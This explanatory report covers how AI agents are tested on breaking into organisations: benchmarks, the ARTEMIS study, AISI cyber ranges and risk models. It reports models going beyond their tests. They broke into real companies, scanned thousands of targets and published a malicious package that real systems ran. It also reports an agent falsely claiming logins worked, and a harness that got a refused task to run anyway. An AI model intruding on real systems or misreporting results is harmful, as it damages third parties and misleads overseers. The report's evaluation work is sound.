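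The attackers who broke into the FortiGate firewalls needed both an open management page and a weak password, so closing the page or requiring a second login check would have stopped them. A count of open management pages would have included every victim, along with many owners whose passwords were strong. A count of unpatched firewalls would not have measured this problem at all.

Neither measure would have been enough for a ConnectWise customer. If Fennick had used the backup service, attackers could have tried to reach its email without contacting any of its four machines. A code sent to an employee's phone doesn't protect an application's account, because the application signs in with no person present. Fennick could only have limited what the application was allowed to do, or noticed it behaving oddly.

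CISA and the FBI have investigated enough of these incidents to say which kind of entry is most common. A count of confirmed break-ins by first point of entry, with attempts listed separately, would help defenders more than another total of exposed consoles.

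## How well do AI agents get in from outside in tests?

AI agents built on models from 2025 could exploit most web flaws when told which site to attack, but they did worse when they had to choose where to look. In 2026, agents got into several real companies from outside, some in authorised tests and some by accident. These cases show that agents can get in, but they don't show how often agents fail.

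### Five tasks

An attacker who starts with only the name Fennick Castings has five tasks to complete:

1. Find what belongs to the target, including machines such as Fennick's rented test server.
2. Choose where to try, which at Fennick means the remote desktop rather than the gateway.
3. Recognise the weakness, such as the contractor's leaked password.
4. Make the exploit or credential work.
5. Confirm entry, by telling a real login from an error page or a honeypot.

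Most tests cover only some of these tasks, so a large improvement in a test score can mean a smaller one in practice. Suppose an agent gets through the first three tasks in 30% of attempts, and then completes the other two half the time. A new model raises that half to 95%:

0.30 × 0.50 = 15%

0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%

On a test of exploitation alone, the new model looks almost perfect. Seven in ten of its attempts on a company would still fail.

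### Exploiting a given application

*CVE-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark of 40 flaws in web applications, each rated at least 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Each application runs in containers and has a reference exploit to show that it can be attacked. Many of the applications are content management systems such as WordPress, and seven are AI applications.

According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity agents that adapt as they work, agents receive a description of the flaw in one of the benchmark's two settings and have to find it themselves in the other. The second setting is called "zero-day" in the benchmark, but all 40 flaws are public, so a model's training data may have included information about them.

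In March 2025, the best published scores were 12.5% (five flaws) when agents were given a description of the flaw and 10% (four flaws) when they were not. The description made little difference, probably because agents at that time struggled to exploit even flaws they knew about.

By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90%. *CyberEvolver* gives the setting for the 2025 scores but not for this one, so its comparison doesn't show whether the model had become better at finding flaws or only at exploiting them. The 90% also comes from version 1.0 of the benchmark, and auditors later found problems with how that version measured success. Version 2.0 fixed some of them. Version 2.1.0 replaced one success criterion, uploading any file to the server, with a harder one, running code there. At least one evaluation on version 1.0 used only 34 of the 40 tasks.

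Even so, these differences are too small to fully explain the rise from about 10% to 90% in eleven months. Scores near 90% also leave version 1.0 little room to distinguish newer models.

A larger benchmark from Wiz has 257 challenges, 176 of which involve detecting known CVEs. The rest cover undiscovered flaws, websites, cloud systems and APIs. Each agent gets three attempts at each challenge. The challenges run in containers cut off from the network so that agents can't look up answers, but this also prevents them from searching the internet for a target's other systems.

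### One site or a whole domain

Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes a more direct test of searching. Wiz and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, built ten websites based on real break-ins, including ones at an airline, a bank and a domain registrar. Each site contained a flaw that led to a hidden text, called a flag. An experienced tester checked that all ten were solvable before the team tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them.

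When pointed at one site at a time, each model solved the same nine of the ten sites. Including failed runs, a success cost less than $1 on six sites and between $1 and $10 on the other three. On those three, the agents found the flag in 30% to 60% of runs, but a run cost about $2, so an attacker could try again. At a 30% success rate, five independent runs would have about an 83% chance of finding the flag at least once.

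In the broad test, the agents received only the domain that hosted all the sites. They solved fewer than nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between subdomains and tested for superficial problems without following up promising leads, whereas the human tester narrowed the search after finding something interesting.

Two of the sites show why searching was hard. On one, the flaw was an open folder with a common name. The agents wrote their own lists of names to try instead of using the much longer lists that come with standard tools, and they failed whenever their list left that name out. The other, the only site that no agent solved, required finding a password in the target's public code repositories, but the agents kept attacking the site itself.

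Wiz also tested an agent on a real incident, in which an intruder had broken into a cloud server that showed visitors only a blank error page. The agent spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on five directories the investigators had supplied, and found nothing. A human investigator then tried a much longer list of directory names and, in about five minutes, found an exposed management page with a default password. The comparison favors the human, who had watched the agent fail and knew what not to try. The agent had also started with information that pointed to the wrong places.

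Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, give a rough idea of what searching is worth. Wiz lists bounties totalling $80,300 for the real flaws behind seven of the solved sites. The agents' cost for one success on each of those seven was at most $34. But the people who earned the bounties had to find the flaw among everything the company had online, whereas the agents started at the right site.

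### A live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents and ten professionals on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 hosts. The team, mostly at Stanford, built its own agent system, ARTEMIS (not ARTEX, the tool in the FBI's warnings). In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to other agents, and a separate component checks their findings.

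This was only partly a test of getting in from outside. Participants received a list of 12 subnets, or blocks of addresses, so they didn't have to work out what the university owned. Seven were reachable from the internet and five only through the university's VPN. Each participant also received an account with a student's permissions. The scores combine flaws from both kinds of subnet.

The professionals worked for up to ten hours, and the team counted the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's 16-hour runs. Scores rewarded flaws that were severe or technically difficult:

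| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Next professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |

An attacker gains nothing from choosing a difficult route, so the severity scores alone may be more relevant. On those scores, the better version of ARTEMIS would still have come second. The professional who came first overall had done a lot of reconnaissance before the official start.

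GPT-5 scored 53.2 in the ARTEMIS agent system but 19.4 in another, CyAgent. A low score can therefore reflect the software around a model as much as the model itself. Claude Code refused the task, but ARTEMIS ran the same model without a refusal.

Lin and colleagues then chose four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They reran the GPT-5 version for up to two hours at a time with different amounts of help. It found three of the four flaws with the most detailed hints, two with medium hints, two with slight hints, one with only the name of the right machine, and none with general information. Since it found each flaw at least once, the team concluded that its difficulty was in recognising weaknesses, not exploiting them.

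Each combination of flaw and hint level had only one run, so chance may have affected the results. For example, in the results table, ARTEMIS found an open remote console when it knew only which machine to examine, but missed it with the most detailed hints. According to the paper's text, ARTEMIS found the console with medium and high hints. The table is probably right, because it matches the paper's statement that ARTEMIS submitted nothing in four of the runs.

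ARTEMIS also had trouble confirming entry. It reported that default passwords had worked when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also tended to report a minor flaw and move on. It did this on the machine with the remote console and missed the serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found.

In other ways, ARTEMIS searched better than people. It could investigate several leads at once, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS also got into an old server that no professional managed to exploit. Modern browsers wouldn't load the server's login page, but ARTEMIS didn't need a browser.

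The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour to run, and the better version cost $59. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so real defences might have stopped some of the work.

### Real companies, by accident

Some of the incidents closest to a test that starts with only a company's name were accidental. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration gave its models internet access during tests run with Irregular. The models had been told they had no such access, so they at first treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. They ran without the misuse safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products.

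In one test, the target was an invented company with the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, then found the real one and broke into it. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In another test, an internal research model couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others. It got into one company's application by using passwords from an exposed debugging page and exploiting a common type of database flaw. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

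A third model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package online, using the name of a package that staff at its fictional target had instructions to install. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner, where the package gave the model passwords for more of that company's systems.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. These counts don't give a success rate, because most of the runs never involved a real target. The figure of one in 9,000 doesn't give one either, because it counts scans rather than attempts to break in, and the model stopped after its first success. The models generally used weak passwords and pages that required no login, much like the criminals in the FortiGate campaign. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

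### Bug bounty programmes

Bug bounty programmes let testers try a company's real defences, often without its security staff knowing when to expect a test. The programmes also attract publicity, so successes are more likely to become known than failures.

On 25 July 2026, researchers at the startup Hacktron combined two critical flaws to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). They used Claude and said the work took under 72 hours (CBS News, *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, 2026). Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, reports that they got in through Discourse, third-party software that runs OpenAI's community forum. OpenAI paid a bounty of $6,500 and said it had fixed the problems. Hacktron's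 team had three people, so this result shows what specialists can do with an AI model rather than what an agent can do alone.

In October 2026 another startup, Cathedral, said its agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded the company, which sells AI security tools. All public accounts of the claim are based on reporting by the Washington Post, which reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report.

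According to that draft, the agents exploited flaws in third-party business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral called it a "wake-up call for every company in America" (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said that customers' conversations, source code and model weights were not affected. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

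The companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Each has a reason to favor its own account, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic has a reputation to defend.

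Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the newspaper's invitation. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though many companies have the same difficulty (凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026)).

The 12 hours may leave out much of the work. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If that took three days, the whole effort lasted about 84 hours. It is unclear whether the agents or their operators decided to switch to the third-party software. That was probably the most important decision in the test, and a scan of Anthropic's own addresses might not have suggested it.

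### Searching a wide perimeter

The tests with a fixed design cover different parts of the work:

| Test | Find what belongs to the target | Choose where to try | Recognise the weakness | Make it work | Confirm entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CVE-Bench*, flaw described | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| *CVE-Bench*, flaw not described | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wiz and Irregular, one site | On one site | No | Yes | Yes | No |
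| Wiz and Irregular, whole domain | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ARTEMIS | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" in the last column means the test provides a clear sign of success, such as a flag. Wiz found that without such a sign, agents reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings.

The broad test by Wiz and Irregular probably understates the cost of searching a real perimeter, because all ten sites had a flaw. An agent that picked one at random would always have picked a vulnerable one. Suppose that only one site in 100 has a usable flaw, that examining a site costs $2, and that the agent exploits the flaw half the time when it reaches the right site. One success then costs:

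$2 × 100 ÷ 0.5 = $400

If every site had a flaw, the attack would cost $4. Having to search for a flawed site raises the cost to $400 in this example, which is still very little to spend on getting into a large company.

None of these tests repeats the comparison between one site and a whole domain with models from 2026, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. The accidents at Anthropic suggest that it has narrowed. In 2025, according to Wiz, agents that got stuck tried variations of the same method, while people changed strategy. In 2026, two models changed their approach without being told to. One couldn't reach its target and scanned thousands of others. The other, Mythos 5, needed an email address to publish its package, failed to get a phone number to sign up for one, and then found an email provider that didn't require a number.

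However, an agent that changes its approach may still choose badly. The model that scanned 9,000 targets needed only to find some it could get into, whereas an agent sent to break into Fennick has only four machines to try.

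## What is missing when a cyber range hands the agent a foothold?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier AI models. Its first two cyber ranges simulate attacks on small, undefended networks "where initial access has already been gained", according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A score on such a range is the chance that an agent reaches its goal once it is inside. The risk to an organisation like Fennick is the chance that an agent both gets inside and reaches its goal, which can be far smaller.

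### Where each range starts

The table compares three AISI ranges with MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks that *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) used to test AI attack systems.

| Range | Where the agent starts | Its goal | What stands in its way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside, with network access | Steal data from a protected internal database | Four subnets, but no defenders or defensive tools | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 runs |
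| Cooling Tower | Inside, with network access | An attack focused on industrial systems | No defenders or defensive tools | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | Effectively inside, because of a set-up error | Control the Windows systems in the research domain | Hardened systems and automated endpoint protection, but nobody watching | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs |
| MHBench | On an attacker's own machine | Capture a key host or key data | Between 22 and 50 hosts in several arrangements | Incalmo: 37 of 40 networks |

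The Last Ones is a 32-step attack across about 20 hosts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, in April 2026, finishing 3 of 10 runs and averaging 22 steps. A later version of the same model finished 6 of 10, but with so few runs, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

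The MHBench figure instead counts the networks in which the attack system captured at least one important asset. Singer and colleagues report separately how reliably it did so. In their system, Incalmo, a language model plans broad tasks, such as infecting a particular server, and specialised programs carry them out. The best earlier system succeeded in only 3 of the 40 networks using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the software around the model made a large difference, as it did with ARTEMIS. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

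MHBench agents don't begin on one of the victim's computers, so they have to take over their first host themselves, though all the flaws they need are publicly known. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI penetration testing, reports that another benchmark, PACEbench, includes five tasks in which the agent must break into an outer machine before it can connect to the internal network. A range can therefore include a small version of the entry step.

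### How Zero Energy lost its outer layer

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, was meant to include one too. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and NCSC helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range, unlike The Last Ones, contains no planted route for the agent to find.

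Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security-testing tools, and received only their objective. They could reach the network but had no login for it. A misconfigured router let them make their traffic look as if it came from inside the network, so they could contact protected services without first breaking into the company's external hosts.

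Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, the agents effectively began from assumed compromise. The next version of the range will separately test starting outside the network and starting with a foothold. That would be the first direct measurement of how much having to gain entry reduces the performance of a model this strong.

Starting from the foothold they were given, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs doesn't prove a 100% success rate, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

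The starting point also matters when interpreting the result. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can carry out new, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, or develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems. According to Thesis9, AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for the GPT-6.2 models. The agents devised new attacks on a hardened network, but "end-to-end" overstates what they did because the runs bypassed the external hosts.

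### A convenient sort of foothold

An attack machine connected to the target's network is an unusual foothold because it comes with all the attacker's tools, and no employee will notice it behaving oddly or switch it off for the weekend. On Fennick's accounts computer, an intruder would have only the contractor's limited rights, possibly with security software monitoring the machine.

But the contractor's account is also a valid login, which an intruder could use to open shared folders and look up other accounts. The agents in Zero Energy didn't have one. A range's starting point can therefore be harder than a real one in some ways and easier in others, so the score isn't necessarily too high.

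### The case for starting inside

Many real attackers also start with a foothold. Someone may have opened a deceptive email, or an employee's password may have leaked. Criminals known as access brokers break into organisations and sell the access to others. An attacker who buys a login to Fennick skips the entry step, so the range covers nearly everything that attacker still has to do.

Insiders don't have to break in either. AISI gave an agent an ordinary researcher's access to a staging environment, a copy of AISI's own research systems, and tasked it with reaching information that such a researcher should not be able to read. Starting from a foothold tested this better than starting from the public internet would have.

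A supplied foothold also keeps an early failure from leaving the later stages of an attack untested. In AISI's April test of Cooling Tower, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the test revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment. An entry step could leave a whole range untested in the same way. If an agent got in on one run in five, AISI would need about 50 runs to get ten observations of what it does next. A full-length run of The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 50 runs would cost up to $4,250, compared with $850 for ten, though runs that failed to get in could stop early.

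Those later observations are useful even when no run succeeds. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 (which anyone can download and run) kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI used results like this to estimate that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If the range began with an unpredictable entry step, much of the difference between two models' averages could come from which one happened to get in more often.

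Finally, tests on a range are lawful and repeatable, whereas real perimeters change from week to week and testing them requires their owners' permission. Agents with internet access may also act outside the limits of a test. In one set of 122 test runs, AISI found 19 such cases across 10 runs. Seventeen of them came from Claude Mythos 5, mostly from one sustained line of activity in late July 2026. Zero Energy had no internet connection, which prevents cases like these but also prevents an agent from looking up anything about its target.

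### What the missing step can change

An attempt at entry can fail, or it can succeed but alert defenders, which may limit the time the attacker has left. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on exercises in which CISA staff played the attackers at two organisations. They gained control of the Windows domain at both, but only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

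The Zero Energy runs were slow enough that an alert at initial access could have given defenders time to stop them. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, and its fastest run lasted 5 hours 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours. A security team that noticed the entry and disconnected the machine within five hours would have interrupted all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they reached the goal, unless the agent had already established access elsewhere. Zero Energy had software that could block some attacks automatically, but nobody to investigate alerts. In The Last Ones, agents could set off any number of alerts without penalty.

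A noisy entry can also affect how carefully the agent must behave afterwards. An agent that enters with one correct password can take its time, but one that got in after hundreds of failed attempts that crashed the login page, as happened at the Check Point gateways in November, may have to hurry or wait for attention to fade. A range that starts the agent inside doesn't test whether it can tell these situations apart.

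The way in also determines what the intruder finds, and the next move can depend heavily on that. In the 2017 Equifax breach, which Singer and colleagues use to show how an attack moves from one host to the next, attackers exploited a known flaw in two external web servers. One of those servers held unencrypted passwords, which the attackers used to get into database servers and eventually take data from 48 databases. If they had landed on a machine without those passwords, they would have needed another route.

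Fennick has three possible landing places, and they differ a lot:

| Foothold | What helps the intruder | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| VPN gateway | Many employees' logins pass through it, and it usually has no security software | Few ordinary tools run on it, and the first flaw may give only limited rights |
| Accounts computer | A valid account, useful files and ordinary Windows tools | The contractor's narrow rights, and perhaps security software |
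| Rented test server | The intruder may control all of it | It has no connection to the office |

A range that always starts from the same place can therefore give a misleading average. Imagine 100 footholds at companies like Fennick. Fifty are on isolated rented servers, from which an agent never reaches the office. Thirty are on staff computers, from which it reaches its goal 60% of the time, and twenty are on gateways, from which it succeeds 80% of the time. The overall rate is:

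0.50 × 0% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.20 × 80% = 34%

If every run on a range started on a staff computer, the result would be 60%. That might be about right if attackers mostly bought logins to office networks. The correct average depends on where attackers first gain access, even though the range is meant to measure only what happens after that.

### One chosen company, or any of 500

A simple model combines an agent's range score with its chance of getting in. Let *a* be the chance that the agent gains a foothold in an organisation with a given amount of effort, and let *r* be the chance that it reaches its goal from there. As an illustration, suppose *r* is 60%, the rate at which Claude Mythos Preview eventually solved The Last Ones, and *a* is 1%, an assumed value because nobody has measured it.

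An attacker who wants Fennick in particular then succeeds with probability:

*a* × *r* = 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.6%

An attacker who doesn't care which company falls can try 500 of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

| Companies tried | Chance that at least one falls | Average number that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.06 |
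| 100 | 45% | 0.6 |
| 500 | 95% | 3 |

The same agent therefore poses little threat to any one named company but will almost certainly compromise someone. Both claims are consistent with a range score of 60%, but neither can be inferred from that score without a value for *a*.

In this model, a better range score can add only a little to the risk. If *r* rises from 60% to 100%, the risk to Fennick rises from 0.6% to 1%. Doubling *a* to 2%, with *r* still at 60%, would raise the risk more, to 1.2%. On networks like Zero Energy, where the best models already succeed in every run, *r* can hardly rise further, but it may still be well below 100% on a network with an alert security team.

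Most of the attacker's spending would also go on trying to get in. Suppose that trying to enter one company costs $5, and that working through a network from a foothold costs $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median for Zero Energy. Trying 500 companies costs $2,500, and working through the five that yield a foothold costs another $840. With three successes on average, each success costs about $1,100, and roughly three-quarters of that pays for entry attempts.

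Both probabilities can rise. An attacker set on Fennick can come back every month, perhaps with a new flaw or a newly leaked password. If each month brings an independent 0.6% chance of success, the risk over two years is about 13%. The attacker can also try again from the same foothold. If each run has a 60% chance of success, at least one of two independent runs succeeds 84% of the time, as long as the first failure doesn't alert anyone or damage the foothold. Larger budgets also help. AISI lets agents use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) on The Last Ones and expects recent models to do better with more.

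### When companies fall together

The 95% figure assumes that each company's chance of being breached is independent of the others', but companies buy the same appliances. In May 2023, attackers got into 22 companies in the Danish energy sector through flaws in their Zyxel firewalls, according to Forescout's *Clearing the Fog of War*. The attacks came in two waves over less than three weeks. Before attackers could use the flaws, those companies might have looked like 22 separate, small risks.

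To see the effect on the model, suppose that in 95% of months an attacker has no good exploit for a popular appliance, and *a* is only 0.2%. In the other 5% of months the attacker has one, and *a* jumps to 16.2%. The average is still 1%:

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 16.2% = 1%

With *r* at 60%, the chance that at least one of 500 companies is compromised in a quiet month is about 45%. In a bad month it is practically certain, and about 49 companies are compromised. Across all months, the chance is about 48%, half of what the independent model gives. The average is still three victims a month, but the harm comes in occasional large waves, which are much harder for police, insurers and incident responders to handle than a steady three a month.

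Fennick's own risk also varies by month, from about 0.12% in a quiet month to nearly 10% in a bad one. An annual average would therefore be a poor guide for the IT manager deciding whether to switch off the gateway this weekend.

Shared defenders can reduce an attacker's chance of success. In Denmark, sensors run by SektorCERT, the energy sector's security centre, quickly detected the attacks and made a rapid response possible. Several companies disconnected from the wider electricity grid and ran on their own for a time. If an attacker has tried 100 of 500 companies when a warning leads the other 400 to close the way in, the chance of at least one success drops from 95% to 45%. But a shared supplier can help the attacker. If one IT firm manages 50 of the companies, a single foothold at that firm may give access to all 50, which is what made ConnectWise attractive to Storm-0940.

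The two probabilities may also depend on each other. A company that leaves a remote desktop open may well have careless administrators inside too. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), a report on an exercise at one organisation, found that leaders had given low priority to a vulnerability their own security team had identified, and that staff needed more training and support to set up software securely and detect malicious activity. Such poor management makes it easier for an attacker both to get in and to carry on once inside.

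Suppose that one company in five is badly run. Attackers get a foothold at 4% of these, and the agent always reaches its goal from there. At the others, they get a foothold only 0.25% of the time, and the agent then succeeds half the time. The averages across all companies are still 1% and 60%, but the combined chance is now:

0.2 × 0.04 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.0025 × 0.5 = 0.9%

This is 50% higher than the 0.6% in the simple model. The extra risk falls entirely on the badly run companies, each of which now faces a 4% chance. A well-run company faces about 0.13%, roughly a fifth of the simple model's figure. An attacker who will accept any company therefore has better odds than in the simple model, but the odds are worse against a particular well-run company.

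The dependence can also be negative. Fennick's test server is the easiest of the four machines to break into and the least useful to an attacker. If many of the easiest entries are abandoned machines on rented servers, a high *a* goes with a low *r*, and multiplying the two averages overstates the danger.

An attacker with scan data would pick 500 companies with a visible weakness rather than choose them at random. This selection raises *a*, as long as the weakness is real.

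### What a realistic perimeter would contain

Designers could use scan data to build the outer layer that most cyber ranges now lack. They could create many small perimeters with a mix of machines similar to real companies', connect each possible way in to a suitable place inside, and run the same agent both from outside and from a foothold. The agent might face a website, a gateway and a forgotten test server in one run, and a single well-maintained gateway and a honeypot in the next.

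Data on particular sectors would make a cyber range more realistic. *Thousands of wind and solar park systems sit exposed on the internet* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Modat and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre found 8,547 exposed systems at wind farms and solar parks in Europe. A designer could use such a survey to decide which kinds of equipment to put online in a simulated wind farm.

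A perimeter is a combination of systems, so the designer needs to know which exposed systems occur together as well as the total. Suppose that scans of 100 solar parks find 40 exposed remote logins and 40 exposed control panels. Those could belong to the same 40 parks or to 80 different ones. The first case gives an attacker fewer parks to try but two ways into each. To tell the cases apart, the designer needs data grouped by owner, but scan data often doesn't show who owns a system.

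Most of the perimeters should have no way in, so measuring *a* directly takes many runs. If *a* is 1%, an agent that tries 100 realistic perimeters will get into one on average, and has a 37% chance of getting into none. The designer can reduce the number of runs by splitting *a* into two factors, the share of real companies that have a usable way in and the rate at which the agent finds and uses it. If 2% of companies have one and the agent succeeds at half of those, *a* is 1%. The designer can measure the agent's success rate with a modest number of runs on perimeters that all have a weakness, and add some secure ones to see how much time the agent wastes and whether it falsely reports success.

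### Obstacles to building it

The other share, *a*, has to come from real-world data, and errors in vulnerability labels distort it. Suppose that a scan flags 20% of companies, one label each, and that 95% of the labels are false, as Huang and colleagues found for one set of Shodan's banner-based labels. Only 1% of companies would then have the flaw. If the agent succeeds half the time, as assumed before, a designer who trusted the labels would set *a* at 10% when the correct value was 0.5%. With *r* at 60%, the model would predict 30 victims among 500 companies instead of one or two. The labels can also make *a* too low, since scans miss leaked passwords and flaws in a company's own software.

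Edge appliances are hard to put in a range because they require commercial licences, some run only on the manufacturer's hardware, and old, vulnerable firmware may be hard to obtain. If the range uses an open-source VPN program instead, an agent may do well by exploiting a flaw that has little in common with those in real gateways.

Even ordinary Windows machines lose some defences in emulation. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that uses virtualisation to protect stored credentials, because it didn't work well when the machines were themselves virtual. The survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes multi-host environments as relatively expensive to build and maintain. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Without much more automation, a range with hundreds of varied perimeters would take longer to build than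 it would stay difficult for models.

Known flaws raise a different problem, because the exploit for a gateway's two-year-old CVE may be in the model's training data. The test is still realistic, since a criminal's model would have been trained on the exploit too, and many real gateways have old flaws. But success on that gateway is weak evidence about what the agent would do in the first days after a new flaw becomes public, when many more companies are vulnerable. Designers could use flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends, though they would have to replace these as newer models are trained. They could also write new applications that contain mistakes, which would better match the attacks on in-house web software in the FBI's list. Scan data gives little help in deciding how common those mistakes should be.

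Credentials are the hardest part to reproduce in a range, because scans don't reveal which passwords work or how far each would get an intruder. After a hunt for intruders, CISA (2025) urged organisations to remove unencrypted credentials from their machines and stop sharing local administrator accounts. A company that has followed this advice can look identical from outside to one that uses the same administrator password on every computer.

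A designer could give the agent a list of 200 leaked Fennick passwords, one of which still works, and a login page that locks an account after five wrong guesses. This would test whether the agent tries the most promising passwords first and stops before it locks staff out. The designer would still have to invent the number of working passwords. Incident responders and insurers could supply better numbers if they recorded how often a leaked password still worked and which machine it gave access to.
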